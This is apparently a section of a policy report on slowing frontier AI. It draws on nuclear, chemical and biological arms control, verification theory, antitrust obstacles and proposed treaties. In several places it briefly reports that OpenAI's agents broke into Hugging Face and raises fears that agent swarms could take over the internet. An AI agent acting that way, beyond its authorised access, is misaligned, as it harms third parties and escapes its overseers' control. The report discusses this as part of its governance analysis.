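The prisoner's dilemma is also a common description of the companies' position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signers said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure."

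In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly backed slowing the rate at which models improve. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

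In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. ABC News quotes him as writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that Altman told the UN Security Council "we could lose control of the future to AI". OpenAI has also shown some restraint. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August.

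A leader can slow down alone without losing first place, but only by as much as its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. But the best open models, which are Chinese, trail by only three to ten months, depending on the test, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. The rest would have to come from China slowing down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. Fudan University in Shanghai published a similar view, that Anthropic's earlier idea of a coordinated pause could work only with effective verification and both American and Chinese participation.

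David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of *regulatory capture*, meaning that he uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks predicts that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting developers with low revenue or training costs.

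The charge is partly persuasive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and the lower compute threshold it supports would cover more small developers unless other exemptions protected them. But a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. Kahn answers the point about China by noting that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. This is a weak reply because labelling rules don't slow AI training.

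### The states that cannot race

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they share the risks of the race with no chance of winning it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in September that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". These countries have different priorities. Finland and its co-signers asked for mandatory testing, whereas the New Delhi declaration put more weight on access to AI.

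The American restrictions of June 2026 made access to the best models a more urgent concern. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government was assessing how much economic and security damage Britain would suffer if it lost access to the best American models. A deal between the United States and China could reduce the danger to countries like Britain but still leave them worse off if the two powers kept the strongest models for themselves.

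### What inspectors would see

Governments often refuse inspections, even though catching cheating early would help sustain cooperation in the repeated game. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who get close enough to detect cheating also learn other secrets, which their own government could use to attack the inspected state or arm against it more effectively.

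In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another tries to detect it. The first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance per period that the secret programme succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race, *G* is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and *k* is the programme's cost per period. The left side is the cheater's expected loss when the deal ends, and the right side is its expected gain.

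With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, *S* = 2 and *k* = 0.1, monitors need at least a 31% chance of detection in each period if the gain is 5. If the gain rises to 8, they need at least 68%, so a decisive weapon requires much closer monitoring.

Access also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If a deal requires a 68% chance of detecting cheating, but the inspected state is safe only with inspections that give up to a 50% chance, no deal is possible. This is true even though both sides would prefer a deal to an arms race. A new inspection method that raised the safe level to 75% would make a deal possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

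Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, was supporting efforts to overthrow him. Full access might have led to Saddam's death, but refusing it helped convince Washington that he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

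The trade-off is probably severe for frontier AI. A data centre that trains a model may also hold its weights, its maker's methods and military work. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change its software as soon as inspectors left. Inspections should be less risky where private companies own the sites and much about them is already public. That describes the United States better than China, so an inspection the United States might tolerate could seem dangerous to China.

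A third party could ease the problem by reporting only whether each state complies, but both states would have to believe that it was neutral and could keep secrets. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book on arms control that social unrest or a change of leadership can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, and those that expected deception choose intensive verification.

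### Giving up something with no substitute

Monitoring would not be enough if states wanted to keep the technology. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, for example, but kept its nuclear weapons. An advanced AI system that outperformed humans at planning, hacking and weapons design might have no ready substitute.

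One possible reply is that "ready substitute" is so flexible that the claim is hard to disprove, since almost any weapon that states have given up has some substitute in hindsight. Few technologies have been this powerful, so the lack of a precedent is also weak evidence about the next one. And a narrow restriction may leave a substitute in place. For example, a government that gave up self-improving AI systems could still use models that people train and test.

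The claim also applies only to development, so it is a serious objection to a cap on training but not to testing before release, capability disclosure or incident notification, which all let development continue. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves think it is too soon to choose between preventing the spread of advanced AI, verified restrictions on it and an international monopoly.

Lamberth and Scharre judge arms control by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on whether states think a weapon's horror or destabilising effect outweighs its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many countries must join. Most states renounced chemical weapons, but nuclear powers kept their far more destructive nuclear weapons because these are uniquely useful politically.

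Here is how three possible limits on AI might fare:

| Limit | Desirability | Clarity | Compliance and checking | Countries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides whether to use nuclear weapons | High: little military value lost, great danger avoided | Good for the final decision, poor for AI advice before it | Easy to obey, hard for a rival to observe | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Warning rivals about runaway AI agents | Fairly high: it prevents misunderstandings but may expose secrets | Poor until states define an incident | Possible, but easy to evade | Two to start with |
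| A cap on training frontier models | Disputed: it could cost a decisive advantage | Good if the cap counts FLOP | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not | Every state able to train such a model |

The test does not weight its factors, so it is better for identifying obstacles than for predicting outcomes. Perceptions of danger can also change quickly, as they did among AI executives after the break-in at Hugging Face. Lamberth and Scharre note that a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces depend on it, which is a reason to reach early agreement on the most dangerous uses of AI. They also find that a treaty's legal status matters less than each side's fear that the other will respond in kind.

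### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly could easily violate it. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled the case.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to permit them through a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

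On 18 September four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that they object to an agreement that makes everyone's paid subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are seeking an injunction and triple damages.

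*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret minutes. It also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, so a company that asks whether safety talks are legal may help someone to sue it.

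The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is the claim that the companies made an agreement. Competitors who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily committed themselves to anything, and American law generally lets them lobby the government together. But if the companies did agree on a pace, safety concerns might not excuse the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public.

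Critics of the industry don't want Washington to grant the waiver. Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), though they think safety talks could be structured without a waiver. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. The effect of a waiver would depend largely on what it covered. Companies can share warnings about jailbreaks or agree on test methods and still compete. If they agreed on release dates or a limit on model capabilities, they would slow the race but also decide how much competition they faced.

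An American waiver would not protect AI companies in Europe. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that since then its only safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors has been for sustainability standards.

A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. But an American law would not bind developers in China, so Congress would have to decide whether to restrain American companies without knowing what Beijing would do.

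## What nuclear governance and arms control have shown

The United States and the Soviet Union also each had to decide whether to show restraint without knowing what the other would do. Their attempts to control nuclear weapons, and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, are only a handful of cases, but they show why some ways of limiting a dangerous technology worked and others failed.

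### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee proposed putting the technology under United Nations control. The committee's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which drew heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a determined government. A new Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

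The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN that June. He wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources and to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the opposite order.

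| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's | States ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Later | The authority takes over dangerous plants; once controls and punishments work, the United States disposes of its bombs | UN committees organise the exchange of information and check compliance |
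| Punishment | Through the UN, with no veto | Through each state's own laws; the veto remains |

If the process had broken down halfway under Baruch's plan, the Americans would have known where the Soviet uranium was and would still have had their bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, they would have destroyed their bombs while the Soviet Union, which was secretly developing its own, might have carried on. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a hidden American veto because Washington could have stopped early without losing much. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

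A fairer order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had several problems that would each have been enough to make it fail, and that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think a deal was possible or desirable. Still, the order gave both sides a good reason to refuse. An AI agreement would have the same flaw if Chinese developers had to open their data centres before American developers accepted any limit. If both sides took small steps at the same time, neither would lose much if the other stopped.

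### Restraint in exchange for access

Under President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised in return not to build weapons. The programme led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority that Baruch had proposed, since it oversees nuclear material but does not own the world's supply. By then uranium had turned out to be more abundant than the planners of 1946 believed, so controlling every mine was no longer realistic.

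The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made this trade legally binding for most of the world. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other parties gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that those five states would negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

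In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries had American or Soviet protection and so less need for a bomb. Trade in peaceful nuclear technology also helped some countries build weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

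A similar trade would be harder to arrange for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The United States and China share less interest in stopping the spread of AI, since Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. Those models also make access a weaker reward, because a country can download one that is only months behind the frontier without promising anything, though the country may still want the chips to run it.

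### Counting declared material, and what Iraq left out

*Nuclear safeguards* are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. For each plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 310 kg and ends with 488 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so 2 kg would be a modest worry and might just be residue in the pipes. But at a very large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% would leave an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals that reveal tampering.

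Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA inspected its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament in 1991 that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of nuclear material (Hansard, 1991), but Iraq had been trying to develop a nuclear weapon.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's uranium enrichment programme only after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear sites. Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams, describes the search in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the first team noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity. Experts from the wartime American bomb project then studied photographs of the buildings, as evidence emerged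 that Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant magnets. The second team arrived unannounced at a military camp, where guards refused them entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq later declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported to the IAEA.

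The IAEA's accounting had been sound, but it covered only what Iraq had declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the agency had concentrated on declared material at declared sites for 20 years, although the law did not limit it to them.

In May 1997 the IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can also take surface and soil samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear work can decline to adopt it.

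AI disclosure rules have the same gap as the early nuclear safeguards. A regulator can thoroughly check a developer's report on a declared model and learn nothing about a model the developer never mentioned. As at Tarmiya, electricity use might reveal a large undeclared data centre.

### What Washington and Moscow could count

The first American-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could see. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The limits did not cover warheads, which satellites could not see inside a missile. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing within the agreement. Developers can get round a compute threshold in much the same way, by drawing more capability from each unit of compute.

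Later treaties used *counting rules*, which assign an agreed number to something that is hard to count directly. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, every Soviet SS-18 missile counted as carrying ten warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, counted each bomber as one warhead, so 60 bombers that could carry 16 weapons each would have counted as 60 warheads instead of 960. The two governments accepted this inaccuracy because the rule was easy to check and both had bombers.

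START I and New START combined their rules with ways to check compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how START I allowed routine and short-notice inspections, as well as permanent teams outside certain factories to check every vehicle big enough to carry a missile. New START dropped the permanent teams but kept inspections and data exchanges. Under it, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. An inspector could choose a missile from the declared list and count its warheads, so a false declaration risked discovery even though nobody checked every missile.

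The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep its SS-25s, and inspectors could not easily tell the two apart inside closed canisters. They identified each missile by measuring the neutrons passing through the canister, because the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's one. The measurement did not show them how the warheads worked. This is a good kind of inspection under Coe and Vaynman's theory, because it reveals compliance and little else.

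New START was already failing before it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's limits. The inspection methods still worked, but relations between the two governments had broken down.

Nothing has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss a reported handshake deal in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, under which the United States and Russia would talk for six months and do nothing drastic in the meantime. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and a source told the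 newspaper that there was no dialogue at all. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on cutting arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

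### Chemical plants and secret laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. Its 193 member states must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of these plants, many of them privately owned. They check that a plant matches its declaration and is not making the most dangerous chemicals, which they can do without knowing everything about the company's business. American chemical manufacturers supported the convention, partly because it restricts trade with countries outside it.

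By July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective with governments determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council.

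Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a *challenge inspection* of another at as little as 12 hours' notice. Three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but the inspected state has no right to refuse it. American law nevertheless lets the president refuse one on national-security grounds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), citing a 2021 source, reports that inspectors have never conducted a challenge inspection. Such inspections may deter very little if states are afraid to demand them of each other.

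The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of three governments that kept its official records. It also ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. Wasil and colleagues report that the programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

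States spent much of the 1990s designing an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected it in 2001. The US ambassador argued that a country breaking the rules could still hide significant work at legitimate sites it had not declared. The government also worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets.

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than nuclear weapons, so the presence of inspectors may not explain why one treaty works and another doesn't. A small laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial, and the same equipment makes vaccines. Model weights are more like bacteria than uranium in how hard they are to inspect for.

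### Five agreements compared

Wasil and colleagues compared these regimes with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Agreement | Who decides | Main breach or dispute | How other states found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | A 35-member board, with 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology | Iran's secret nuclear programme | An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
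| START treaties | A joint commission, by consensus | Russia stopped inspections | Russia did it openly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A 41-member council, usually by two-thirds majority | Syria's chemical attacks | Attacks in public, then investigations |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | All members, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Russia did it openly at meetings |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Conferences of all members | Biopreparat | Scientists defected |

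They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification. They also recommend a permanent role for the leading AI states, technical staff who can keep up with the field, and benefits for those who join. International bodies often have to leave punishment to others, usually the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block it.

Routine inspections did not uncover the secret programmes in Iran, Iraq or the Soviet Union. An opposition group exposed Iran's, a war exposed Iraq's, and two defectors exposed the Soviet Union's. Inspections still helped in Iran, where IAEA teams followed up the claims and confirmed the breach. An AI agreement would therefore need protected ways for employees to report violations, as well as inspectors who can act on those reports.

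Putting a compute threshold in a technical annex makes it easier to revise only if no single state can block the change. Under a consensus rule like Wassenaar's, one member could keep an obsolete threshold in place for years.

### What arms controllers make of AI

In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the OPCW's scientific advisers find that AI is already helping chemists plan how to make molecules and predict how toxic they will be. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a chemical weapon. The advisers pay particular attention to automated laboratories that people can run remotely. These could change the signs inspectors look for, because a weapons programme might need fewer skilled chemists.

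They recommend monitoring AI continuously, building ties with other organisations and developing indicators of misuse that member states can share. They also think AI could help with inspections, for example by finding inconsistencies in thousands of declarations, with people checking the results. The European Union and the United States helped to pay for the work and China hosted one of the meetings, so rivals can evidently study a shared danger together when nobody has to give up a capability.

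The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has little authority over AI companies. It cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results, even results about chemical weapons, as Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. He proposes that developers should have to submit such results to an outside body with the right expertise. OPCW member states must already forbid people under their jurisdiction from helping anyone make chemical weapons. A government could build on that duty to require tests of chemical ability before release, without waiting for a treaty on AI.

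Other specialists in arms control see AI companies as a new kind of actor in their field. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that companies' decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable measurement can establish in advance that an AI system will do no harm. This gap matters less for an agreement that limits chips or training runs, which inspectors can measure physically.

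### Testing the comparison point by point

| Point | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on governing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Easier now, harder over time |
| Copying | A thief has to remove material | A thief can copy the weights and leave the original | Much harder |
| Ownership | States ran the early programmes | Private companies build most models | Somewhat harder |
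| Civilian value | Mainly power, medicine and research | Useful in most kinds of work | Harder to restrict, easier to offer benefits |
| Speed | Years to build plants and weapons | New models every few months | Much harder |
| Visibility | Tests, silos and radiation | Data centres, but not what they compute | Harder |
| Agreement on the danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Experts and governments disagree | Harder |

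Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. They are physical, expensive and hard to make. Very few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones, whereas many countries have uranium. But chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to detect. The compute needed for a given AI ability also falls perhaps sixfold a year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same over decades. A stock of chips too small to matter today could therefore be enough in three years.

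The accounting method used for nuclear material cannot detect the copying of model weights. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a shortfall in the plant's books, but copying a model's weights leaves the developer's files intact, so an inspector who counts them will find nothing missing. Inspectors also cannot reverse an open-weight release, whereas in Iraq they could collect the uranium and destroy the magnets.

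Private ownership of AI means that governments have to regulate companies that have their own lawyers, lobbyists and foreign customers. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that this is possible.

A broad ban on AI would sacrifice far more civilian value than a ban on nuclear weapons would have in 1946. Governments could offer a lot in return for restraint, such as chips or access to the best models. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but AI's military value has no obvious limit. That makes mutual limits harder to reach, because neither side can decide it has enough.

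Arms control agreements can take years to reach, which is a serious problem for any treaty on AI. Twenty-two years passed between the Baruch Plan and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and six between the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program and the Additional Protocol. Open-weight developers can catch up with a frontier AI model in less than a year.

Satellites can find a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power lines, much as they found missile silos. They can't distinguish a computer training a forbidden model from one serving customers. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a successful training run may leave no sign outside the building.

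The lack of agreement on the danger of AI matters less than it first appears. Almost everyone understood what had happened to Hiroshima, and the superpowers still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Their shared fear seems to have become more useful after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led them to war. The break-in at Hugging Face has persuaded some AI executives to support a slowdown, but it was a much milder warning.

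A few differences favour coordination on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that today's great powers have more in common and know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

### Whether the comparison misleads

Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon, while AI is a general technology used throughout the economy. Thinking of AI as a bomb can make a race seem natural and secrecy seem wise, and can suggest that one agency with inspectors would solve the problem. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, and that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA as a model. Nuclear history also happened only once, so nobody can know whether the NPT would have worked without the Cold War alliances, or whether a different plan could have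 succeeded in 1946.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Ideas such as deterrence help people describe a rivalry precisely, failed plans show what to avoid, and the ambition of the 1946 proposals makes it easier to discuss bold ones now. The first two uses are convincing, but the third is riskier. The same history also makes a secret national crash programme easier to imagine, and some people already call for a Manhattan Project for AI.

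A stronger reply is that governments can borrow individual tools without the whole system. Each tool worked under certain conditions, which can be checked for AI one at a time. A counting rule needs a visible object that roughly tracks the danger, and large clusters of chips meet that condition for now. Data exchanges and notifications need only two willing governments and enough spot checks to make lying risky. Material accounting needs something a thief cannot copy, so it could work for chips but not for model weights. The neutron test needed a physical difference between allowed and banned items, and nobody has yet found a reliable equivalent for training runs.

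Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for technical methods that do not exist yet. But greater access can also expose secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

The tools for verifying nuclear agreements took time to develop, and much of the work came before the agreements that relied on them. American satellites were photographing Soviet missile sites more than a decade before the 1972 arms limits. In the mid-1960s, a few years before the NPT took effect, the physicist Bob Keepin started a programme at Los Alamos to measure nuclear material without damaging it. IAEA inspectors still train there. If governments want the option of a verified AI agreement, they need to fund the instruments before they agree on what to limit.

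## Proposed treaties and international institutions

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would need such instruments. No government has adopted any of them, but the drafts identify specific choices that negotiators of global rules would have to make. The institution that the Call for Control asked UN members to explore could follow almost any of these designs.

| Design | What it restricts | Who must join first | Who decides | What members gain | What it assumes |
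|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty | Large training runs, unmonitored chips, some research | US and China | US and China, each with a veto | Supervised use of AI chips; safety from others' projects | Governments fear superintelligence more than each other |
| One world laboratory | All advanced AI development elsewhere | Every state with large data centres | The laboratory's members | Shared benefits and no race | States will trust a very powerful organisation |
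| Country certification | Trade with countries whose AI rules fall short | A few large markets | A board of leading AI states and others | Access to members' markets and chips | Regulators can trace the AI behind a product |
| Chips for Peace | Dangerous models at home; chips for outsiders | US and its democratic allies | Members together, with national enforcement | Chips, models and aid | The allies keep control of chip supply |
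| Framework convention | More or less, depending on each model's risk | A core group, later everyone | A political council with scientific advice | Shared benefits and a say in decisions | Scientists can estimate the risk |
| Company proposals of 2026 | Mostly releases; in one case training too | US | Mainly an American body | Little that is specific to other countries | Others will follow American rules |

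### A treaty against superintelligence

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building *artificial superintelligence*, defined as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The ban would last until researchers knew how to build such AI safely, which might take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium.

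The MIRI draft limits training by compute:

| Kind of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Any | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed techniques |
| Any | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

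The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the cap.

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no company could legally train another like it. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, since the weights of many are public. The lower threshold for post-training would stop anyone from improving those models much.

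Members would also have 120 days to place every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared, monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could reach the monitored range but would struggle to reach the banned one.

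Better algorithms would soon let the hidden cluster do in a week what now takes two years, a roughly hundredfold reduction in compute. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after ln 100/ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If the factor is six, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same reduction would take about 2.6 years.

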